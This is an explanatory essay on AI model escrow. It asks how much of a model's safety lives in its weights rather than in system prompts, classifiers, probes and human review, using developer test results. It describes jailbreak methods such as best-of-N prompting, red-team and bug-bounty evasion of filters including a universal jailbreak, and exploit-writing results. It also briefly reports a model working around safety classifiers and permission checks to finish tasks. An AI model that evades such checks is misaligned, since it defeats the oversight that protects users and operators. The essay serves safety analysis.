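# Does an escrowed AI model stay safe once its developer's safeguards are gone?

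## What a model deposit contains and what surrounds a model in use

In AI escrow, a neutral third party stores the working parts of an AI model and hands them to a customer or a government if the model's developer fails or withdraws. The main part is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Businesses have used the same kind of contract for ordinary software for years.

A hospital might use a language model to draft discharge letters and answer patients' questions at night. If the developer closes, the escrow agent delivers the weights, and the hospital's engineers load them onto their own servers. The model will write as fluently as before, but it may be less safe, because the weights don't include the filters, monitoring and review team that the developer ran around it. The safety of the hospital's copy depends on how much of the model's good behaviour came from the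 weights rather than from those safeguards.

### The contract, the deposit and the weights

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines escrow in general as an arrangement in which an independent third party, the agent, holds assets for two or more parties to a contract. In software, those parties are the vendor and the customer who runs the program. Release conditions are the events that entitle the customer to the material. According to SCL's *Software Escrow*, the usual ones are the vendor's bankruptcy or insolvency, or its failure to provide adequate maintenance. The customer or government with that entitlement is the beneficiary, and everything the developer gives the agent is the deposit.

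Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a guide from a company that sells the service, adds conditions specific to AI, such as a steep price rise or the retirement of the model version a customer relies on. The beneficiary notifies the agent, who informs the developer, allows time for a dispute, and then delivers the material. The beneficiary gets the right to run the material but does not own it. Codekeeper also uses Anthropic's withdrawal of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a sales argument in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*.

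According to Codekeeper, a complete deposit has four parts: the weights with their version histories and training data; the configuration files for hosting the model; the prompts and agent definitions; and the workflows that connect the model to other systems. The list includes access controls and rate limits but not safety filters or monitoring. In Codekeeper's most thorough verification, engineers rebuild the system in a test environment and confirm that the model loads, the prompts execute and the workflows run. A model could pass all these checks and still help someone carry out a poisoning. Actual deposits may also contain less than the full list, because Codekeeper says not every contract needs every part, and incomplete deposits are a long-standing problem in software escrow.

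A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights, and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training sets the weights. The main training run uses a huge amount of text, and the developer then trains the model further to act as an assistant. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave well. Safety training adjusts the same weights as the rest of training, so there is no separate file of refusals that an agent could forget to deliver. If the hospital has the right weights, it has whatever safety training put into them.

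### One harmful request, step by step

Developers rarely rely on safety training alone. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that all twelve company policies then published included commitments to safeguards on deployed models. Anthropic has described its safeguards in enough detail to trace a single request through them.

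Anthropic documented Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Suppose a user asks it for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to break into a hospital's records server.

A user's account determines which version of the model they get. Anyone may use Claude Fable. The same underlying model is also offered as Claude Mythos, which has looser restrictions, but organisations must apply for it through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the newest pair (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Our would-be intruder has an ordinary account and therefore gets Fable.

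The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, it includes safety instructions. Anthropic also tests the model without a system prompt, which is how developers can run it through the programming interface (API).

Cybersecurity requests next face two input checks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models. The first is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Whatever the probe flags goes to a classifier, a separate AI system, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a document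 can trigger a block even when the user's message is innocent.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. This refusal comes from safety training and is the only step in the sequence that depends on the weights alone.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that screen for harmful outputs as well as harmful requests. If the model starts to answer, they can cut it off partway. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable fallback model then takes over the conversation and the user sees a notice. The fallback is Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for those about biology and chemistry. Customers who reach Fable through the API have to set up a fallback themselves; until they do, a blocked request stops without one.

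The exchange is then stored, by default for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that can't be detected by checking a single request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its classifiers to allow what they are meant to refuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. The whole series is obviously an attack, even though any one variation may look like a clumsy question. Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access.

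The table sets these layers against a deposit that holds only the weights.

| Layer | Where it resides | In a deposit of weights alone? | What the beneficiary would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Staff and account records | No | Its own rules on who may use the model |
| System prompt | Text | No | The text, or a new one |
| Input probe | Small separate model tied to the main one | No | The probe and the code that reads activations |
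| Input classifier | Separate model | No | The classifier's own weights |
| The model's own refusal | Weights | Yes, if the weights are the safety-trained version | Nothing more |
| Output classifier | Separate model | No | The classifier's own weights |
| Fallback model | Separate model | No | A second full set of weights |
| Stored logs | Storage and software | No | Its own storage and search tools |
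| Human review | Staff | No | Trained reviewers |

Only one row is marked yes, but the rows marked no differ greatly. A system prompt is a text file, so leaving it out of a deposit would be careless. Classifiers can also be supplied with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists releasing a safety classifier alongside the weights as an example of best practice. The developer need not hold the logs either. Anthropic's *Covered Models* announces an option for business customers to store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

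The hardest safeguards to preserve are those that depend on people, because an escrow agent cannot store a review team or the experts who keep a classifier up to date. The developer could also watch an attack develop across many customers, which no single beneficiary can do. The hospital will see only its own traffic.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The exploit request tests whether a model refuses to help a malicious user. Developers' published tests most often use "safe" in this sense. A standard measure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers without assisting the harm. Anthropic computes it over requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and grades strictly, so an answer that discourages drug use but includes procedural detail can still count as a failure.

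The score treats all failures alike, so the ten bad answers in the example could concern party drugs or nerve agents. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so Anthropic also reports an over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refuses.

The hospital probably worries more about a patient who writes at three in the morning that she has stopped eating and sees no point in going on. She has no malicious purpose, and a flat refusal would be a bad answer. "Safe" here means that the model treats ordinary and vulnerable users well, and developers test for this separately, with conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and children. The classifiers that send Fable's users to a fallback model target offensive cybersecurity, biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities and a narrow set of AI development tasks, so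 they are unlikely to fire for this patient. She depends mostly on the weights and the system prompt, so a hospital that lost all those classifiers but kept the prompt might serve her about as well as before.

If a ministry lets the model work through its files as an agent, taking actions with software tools, the model may also do damage on its own initiative. A filter that looks for harmful requests would catch little of this, because the user's request is harmless. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Such evidence comes from audits and logs of the model's actions. The safeguards that matter most here are limiting what the model can access and having someone monitor it.

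A model can become safer in one of these senses without becoming safer in another. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but did better on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The results diverged even though the tests overlap, since the audit also counts cooperation with misuse. A contract that promises a "safe" model without saying in which sense therefore gives the beneficiary very little assurance.

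### Which weights?

The same weights can underlie more than one product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a contract that names either product covers the weights of both. A customer who paid for Fable and receives its weights from escrow therefore has the model that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted organisations under the name Mythos, without even the safeguards that Mythos keeps.

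A single product name can also cover several sets of weights. Developers save snapshots during training, and Anthropic mentions a helpful-only version, which is made for testing and has no training to refuse harmful requests. Testers use such versions to learn what a model could do for an attacker if its refusals failed, and Anthropic uses one to play the attacker in automated tests of its safeguards. If the hospital received a helpful-only version, it would have a model that knew as much as the one it had been using but lacked the training to refuse.

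Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and uses almost the same words for the helpful-only version, which makes the two easier to confuse. Mythos has been through safety training, so the phrase refers to protections outside the weights, whereas the safeguards missing from the helpful-only version include the safety training itself. If a lawyer copied the phrase into a deposit schedule, the deposit could contain either model.

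Escrow customers normally want the deposit to be as complete as possible, and Codekeeper's list includes version histories. Read literally, that term could cover early snapshots from before safety training and perhaps the helpful-only version. It would be safer for the contract to name only the final version that the developer served to customers, and to identify that file by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

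### Evidence from substitutes

A brief search in December 2026 found no report of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) leaving escrow. The evidence therefore has to come from situations that resemble such a release.

The closest comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting a model can monitor usage, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy. A company that hosts its model can also roll out a fix to every user, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. After an insolvency, there may be nobody left to write the fix.

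An escrow release only partly resembles an open-weight release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names five properties of downloadable weights: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use. An escrow release shares most of these but not broader access, because the weights go to one known organisation under a contract. That organisation can also check and monitor its own users if it makes the effort. Open-weight models are therefore a fair guide to how weights behave without their developer, but not to who will use them. They also trail the best closed models, by less than a year on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s estimate, so a beneficiary may hold a more capable model than any open-weight model outsiders have been able to test.

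Developers' own tests fill part of that gap. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and its harmful-request tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in production. Both tested frontier weights in close to the state a beneficiary would receive them, but Anthropic sells the model, ran most of the tests itself and chose what to publish.

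## Developers' tests of the same weights with and without a system prompt

For the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran the same safety tests on one set of weights in two configurations. In one, testers used the API with no system prompt. In the other, they used claude.ai with a near-final version of the system prompt planned for its launch there. Neither configuration had Anthropic's production classifiers or monitoring, so the API results come close to describing the weights alone.

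The system prompt had a large effect in long conversations about suicide. Its effect on single harmful requests looks small or very large, depending on how it is measured.

### Single harmful requests

Anthropic ran single-turn tests, which consist of one message and one answer, on several recent models. The tests used harmful requests and matching harmless ones, which show whether a model refuses too often.

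| Model | Harmless response rate, no prompt | Harmless response rate, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
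| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | Not on claude.ai | 0.03% (± 0.02) | Not on claude.ai |

Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 94.67% of the harmful requests without the system prompt and to 99.53% with it. The first rate is about 95% of the second, so by this measure the weights alone produce nearly all of the product's good behaviour.

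Counting failures gives a very different impression. The model failed on 5.33% of requests without the system prompt and 0.47% with it, so the prompt removed (5.33 − 0.47) / 5.33, or about 91%, of the failures. The same calculation gives 85% for Fable 5, 76% for Sonnet 5 and 60% for Opus 5.

Both calculations estimate how much of the model's safety is in the weights, but they use different denominators. The 95% figure is a share of all the good answers, most of which the model gives without the prompt, while the 91% figure is a share of the bad answers. The 95% figure is more useful to a hospital manager who wants to know whether the model will behave much as before after an escrow release. The number of failures is more useful for estimating harm. A thousand harmful requests would produce about 5 bad answers with the prompt and 53 without it, or eleven times as many.

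The 95% figure also depends heavily on how hard the test is. If Anthropic doubled the test set by adding requests so blatant that the model always refused them, both failure rates would halve, and the weights' apparent share of good behaviour would rise from 95% to nearly 98% with no change to the model. The prompt would still remove 91% of the failures.

Neither number measures how much safety training contributes. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give the same requests to the helpful-only version, which its comparison leaves out. The numbers also don't cleanly separate the weights' contribution to safety from the system prompt's. The prompt works because training taught the model to follow system prompts, and the same text might do much less for a version trained differently.

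Many of the failures are also fairly mild. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection, then described how to make the injection safer, which is advice a clinic for drug users might also give. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, which also scored slightly below Opus 5 on single harmful requests, again mainly because of drugs.

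The system prompt changes which model looks safest. Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five models without the prompt, but with it, Fable 5.1 nearly tied with Fable 5 for the highest score and Opus 5 came last. A customer who compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on claude.ai and chose the safer product for escrow would have picked the model that scored lower without the prompt.

Fable 5.1 also refused 0.34% of harmless requests with the system prompt, compared with none without it. Over a thousand requests of each kind, the prompt prevents about 49 bad answers and causes three or four needless refusals. But a hospital will receive far more innocent questions about overdoses than malicious ones. Once harmless sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the needless refusals outnumber the bad answers prevented. The hospital might still want the prompt, since a needless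 refusal usually does less damage than a dangerous answer.

### Long conversations

For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, its policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rubric, so a score on self-harm can't be compared directly with one on elections.

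| Model | Suicide and self-harm: no prompt | Suicide and self-harm: claude.ai prompt | Child safety: no prompt | Child safety: claude.ai prompt | Elections: no prompt | Elections: claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | 84% (± 6) | 100% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) | 91% (± 4) | 87% (± 4) |
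| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) | 88% (± 6) | 93% (± 5) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not on claude.ai | 89% (± 5) | Not on claude.ai | 93% (± 5) | Not on claude.ai |

On suicide and self-harm, the two ways of counting no longer give very different results. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 had 64% as many good conversations as with it, and adding the prompt removed 85% of the failures. On single messages on the subject, the model scored 99.30% without a prompt. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would conclude that the weights could handle suicidal patients without a system prompt.

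If the error bars are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points either way implies a test of only about 50 conversations. Even so, the true rate would be between 46% and 74% without the prompt and at least 87% with it, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of the same model, so the gaps between their scores without a prompt are probably noise (58% and 54% on self-harm, 88% and 93% on elections). Fable 5.1's apparent advantage over either of them on self-harm is probably noise too.

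Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found that, in conversations about self-harm, the model sometimes conceded that hurting oneself can bring relief. It sometimes agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, or made a bad experience with a crisis service sound slightly worse. All of these answers also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to human support, but a person in distress may not give each part equal weight. When users described severely restricting their food, the model tended to calculate calorie figures, usually to persuade them to eat more. It did this less often with the claude.ai prompt. This is probably the most relevant finding in the tests for the hospital's patient who has stopped eating.

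The child-safety failures had a different cause. Without the prompt, the model sometimes accepted a user's claim to be asking for academic or protective reasons and then gave specifics about how abusers groom children. Anthropic notes that published child-protection material is equally detailed. The reviewers saw related problems in other subjects, where the model helped before establishing what the user wanted or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The prompt only partly corrected these problems.

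The prompt made no clear difference in conversations about elections, where Fable 5.1 scored 90% without it and 88% with it. In conversations about biological weapons, the prompt raised Fable 5.1 from 73% to 89%, but the older Fable 5 scored 94% without any prompt. A good prompt could not fully make up for Fable 5.1's weaker weights on this topic, so a beneficiary worried mainly about these weapons would have done better with the older model.

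These tests are biased in favour of the prompt. Anthropic wrote the scenarios, supplied the model that plays the user, graded the answers and wrote the prompt. It also revised the prompt before launch to correct faults its reviewers had noticed. If the final test used the same scenarios that exposed those faults, the score with the prompt partly measures how well Anthropic fitted the prompt to the test. The scores without the prompt don't have this problem, and they matter more to a beneficiary who receives only weights.

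The simulated users are also much easier to handle than a real attacker. They follow a script that pushes gradually towards a harmful answer, and they do not try hundreds of phrasings, study which ones work and start again. So these tests show fairly well how a released model would respond to distressed or opportunistic users, but they give only an upper limit on how well it would resist someone determined to break it.

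Anthropic didn't make the same comparison for agents. When it tested whether the model would refuse malicious work as a coding agent, it always used the standard system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests. A ministry planning to run the weights as an agent with its own instructions has no figure for how often the model refuses such requests without a system prompt.

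### Repairs in the prompt and repairs in the weights

Fable 5 had the same weakness on self-harm as Fable 5.1. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that it handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that it needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt. In the table, the prompt raised Fable 5's self-harm score from 58% to 100%. Fable 5.1 scored only 60% without the prompt, so the next model's weights still had the problem.

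Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic again added an instruction to the system prompt, this time telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user insists that it is. The prompt already told the model not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. Clinicians dispute the use of these substitutes.

Fixing faults through the system prompt is sensible for a product, because a developer can rewrite a paragraph in an afternoon, whereas retraining takes longer and may cause other problems. But each such fix widens the gap between the product an escrow customer tried and the weights it would receive. It also gives the developer less reason to fix the weights, since users of the product no longer see the fault.

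The claude.ai system prompt includes an instruction to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, and Anthropic tests this with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. Without the prompt, Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. The newer weights depend less on the instruction, so a beneficiary running them without it would lose little even-handedness.

A change of prompt can also make a model behave much worse. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI attributed these to an update in the instructions and code around the model and said that the model itself was not at fault. Blaming the instructions was less embarrassing for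 xAI than blaming the model, and outsiders could not check the explanation by running the same weights with the old prompt. Still, both episodes started suddenly and ended quickly, which fits a change in the instructions better than a change in the weights.

After an escrow release, the beneficiary writes the system prompt, which could undo some of the safety built into the weights, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than its other recent models to follow system prompts that told it to say things it knew were false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A contract can require the developer to deposit a good prompt, but it needs another clause to require the beneficiary to use it.

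### Putting the prompt in the deposit

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard to preserve. Anthropic describes the one on claude.ai as public, so a beneficiary could copy it even if the deposit left it out. According to Anthropic's figures, running the model without it would remove most of the protection against failure in the conversations where the weights perform worst.

However, the prompt was written for Claude.ai, which admits only adults, while a hospital also treats children. It sends users with eating disorders to the helpline of an American charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, which would be little use to a patient in Lyon. Such details can go out of date even in the United States. The prompt names that helpline because another one, which people still commonly recommend, has closed. After three years in escrow, the prompt might send patients to a number that no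 longer works unless somebody at the hospital noticed.

The system prompt was also written for a particular model. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, passes on advice that prompts for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable and that users should consider revising or removing them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the version that replaced Fable 5.1 in November 2026, also has a section on instructions written for earlier models. This advice is mostly about how well a model works, and there is no direct evidence that an old prompt makes a new model unsafe. But Anthropic adjusted its self-harm instructions to the faults of one model, and another model may have different faults. A developer that updates the weights in a deposit should replace the prompt at the same time and record which prompt belongs to which weights.

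Many business customers never had the claude.ai prompt. A hospital that builds its own service on the API normally writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai. If the hospital has done this well, an escrow release removes nothing from its system prompt, which is already on the hospital's own computers. If the hospital wrote only a few lines about tone and opening hours, its patients may already be getting something close to the 60% model, and the release will not make that part worse.

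The hospital can find out which case applies to it while the developer is still in business. It could run realistic patient conversations through the API three times, once with no system prompt, once with its own and once with the public claude.ai prompt, and have its clinicians grade the answers. Anthropic's classifiers would still be running, but they would seldom interfere with a conversation about self-harm. A few hundred conversations in each run would give narrower error bars than Anthropic's, and the results would apply to the hospital's own patients and prompt.

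## Tests with the filters switched on and off

A system prompt can only influence what a model writes, but a classifier can block the answer, so it still protects people when safety training and the prompt have both failed. Fable and Mythos share their weights but not their filters, so comparing them is a good test of how much protection an escrow customer would lose without the classifiers.

### How a classifier works

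According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), building a classifier starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and Anthropic adds translations and versions that imitate known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from these samples to tell allowed content from forbidden content. Its training also includes harmless requests from a contractor, to discourage it from blocking too much.

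In the first system, Constitutional Classifiers, an input classifier read the request and an output classifier read the answer while the model was still producing it. The 2025 paper of the same name reports that the output classifier stops many common kinds of jailbreak, and that the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic could have tried to train all of this into the main model, but a separate classifier is smaller, and Anthropic can change it without affecting the main model's other behaviour. It made such a change in June 2026, after researchers reported a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic can also run different classifiers for different customers.

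The probe that screens Fable's traffic depends more on the main model than the classifiers do, because it reads that model's activations and was fitted to one particular set of weights. If a deposit paired a new model with the previous model's probe, the software might run without errors but catch very little.

### The safety margin

A classifier can score each text, and the operator then blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits what many jailbreaks achieve, since an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model, and Anthropic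 reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured the trade-off in a small experiment. They put a filter called Jev, which returns a probability that a text is harmful, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound alarming.

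| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Jev blocks requests scoring 0.5 or more | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Jev blocks at 0.9 and checks answers to requests scoring 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

"Answered" here means only that the model didn't refuse. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found 34 harmful, so 73.2% is somewhat too high as a measure of harmful answers.

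One harmless question that the stricter setting blocked was "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59. A hospital could hardly use a filter that blocks that question. The looser setting allowed it, but more than doubled the number of harmful prompts answered. Ordinary users would see a false-alarm rate below 10.8%, since most of their questions don't sound alarming, but a hospital's night service would get more questions that do.

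Moving a classifier's threshold only trades false alarms for missed harmful queries, or the reverse. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting much more harm through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but published no before-and-after miss rates in the announcement.

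For the hospital, therefore, the date of the classifier matters as much as its presence. The July version would probably have sent a patient's question about a lab result to the fallback model, while Fable would usually have answered it under the August version. If a contract identifies the weights by fingerprint but specifies only "the safety classifier", the hospital could end up with the wrong version.

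The margin also affects work unrelated to hacking or biology. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity filters had fired on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. The newest pair are much closer on a related science benchmark, at 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Still, a beneficiary's engineers may find that the model works slightly better without its filters, which would give them a reason to leave the filters off.

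### The same weights as Fable and as Mythos

In one test with the safeguards off, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes from 50 categories in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working exploits. An exploit counted as complete only if it read a secret and copied it to another directory. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser. It gave the model the crashes, ran only the browser's JavaScript engine, and left out the sandbox and other defences that surround it. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in the next version. But in a separate test on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, with several defences switched on, the model was able to execute any code it chose in 222 of 410 runs.

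Anthropic published no matching scores for Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity capability tests and Opus 4.8 took over, so Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no gain over Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to a fallback model, and Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody was trying to evade the filters in that test, so it measured how much the filters cover rather than how well they resist attack.

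Outside testers hired by Anthropic attacked the filters on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable alone. Its testers produced a complete exploit in four sessions, but each time a second, weaker model supplied critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 questions, neither of which was among the 100 that Gray Swan classed as plainly harmful.

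These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the testers, and a government or criminal group could spend far more than a few dozen hours. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) during a brief first look at Fable 5. Anthropic says breaking Fable 5.1's safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

The model had already been through safety training when it produced the 245 exploits. The training didn't prevent this, probably because the test set a technical task that security researchers do legitimately. The same model refused about 90% of openly malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training seems to make the model refuse mainly when a request shows signs of bad intent, whereas Fable's classifiers block whole kinds of work, such as searching compiled programs for flaws, even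 when the user's purpose may be innocent. Without the classifiers, an attacker who hid their intent would meet little resistance.

Mythos as customers normally use it is better protected than a bare model, because it still has its safety training, its users are vetted, and its traffic is stored for 30 days. Some customers also keep some of the filters. When Anthropic announced its access programme for biologists in June 2026, it planned to remove their biology and chemistry filters but leave the cybersecurity filters in place.

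A beneficiary running Fable's weights without the developer's filters would have Mythos without the vetting. The developer could check the beneficiary before signing the contract, but not every employee who later gets access or a thief who copies the files. The Firefox result is a better guide to what those people could do with the model than any result measured on Fable.

### Two layers in one formula

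If the only protections are the model's own refusals and one filter, the harm that gets through is a simple product:

harmful answers delivered = (share of harmful requests the model would answer) × (share of those the filter misses)

The second factor counts only requests that the model would have answered, because a filter adds no protection by blocking a request the model would refuse anyway.

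In an early-2025 experiment, Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so the filters missed about 5% (4.4 / 86) of the attacks that the model would have answered.

Removing the filters would raise the share of harmful answers from 4.4% to 86%. Removing the model's own refusals but keeping the filters would raise it only to about 5%, if the filters missed the same share of the requests the model had previously refused. An escrow deposit containing only the model's weights would have preserved its refusals but not the filters, which were more effective against these attacks.

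That conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of request. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, and the model tested dates from October 2024. On the ordinary harmful requests in Anthropic's recent tests, Fable 5.1's weights gave a harmless answer about 95% of the time without any filter or prompt. So a careless or opportunistic user would notice the missing filters much less often than a skilled attacker.

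The average miss rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who has found a method that works. In a bug bounty on a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight forbidden questions. The filters held for five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, so the filters' miss rate against that person was 100% on this test.

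Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration. On its own service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers to fix any weakness it found. A classifier taken from escrow would also stay unchanged unless the beneficiary had people able to update it. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, while a real attacker would have to find that out by trying the answers.

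The first system also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. Its successor, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs much less and is harder to break. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the old system had gaps because it checked requests and answers separately, and an answer can look harmless without the request. The new classifier checks both together. In tests with human attackers, this change alone cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power.

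Anthropic reduced the extra computation by putting the probe, which needs little compute, in front of the classifier. Fable's cybersecurity filters use the same arrangement. The complete system adds about 1% to the compute required. Over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, while the first system had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.4% success rate, which was measured on a fixed set of prompts.

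If such a system added 1% to the cost of running the model, a beneficiary would have little financial reason to go without it, but getting one that matched the model's weights would be difficult.

### When one request defeats both layers

People often test a model and a filter separately and multiply the two failure rates. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of all harmful requests. Multiplying gives 0.25%, which is correct only if the failures are unrelated. If the same requests defeat both the model and the filter, 5% get through, twenty times as many.

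An attacker tries to find exactly those requests. The layers may also share blind spots, since Claude writes the training samples for the classifiers that guard it. The probe may help, because Anthropic found that it and the external classifier each caught things the other missed.

When people aren't trying to beat the filter, multiplying its miss rate by the rate at which the model alone answers harmful prompts can accurately predict how many get answered. Jev missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, or 3.1%, and the model alone answered 73.2%, which predicts about 16 harmful answers. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted 17. The model refused the other five prompts that Jev had missed.

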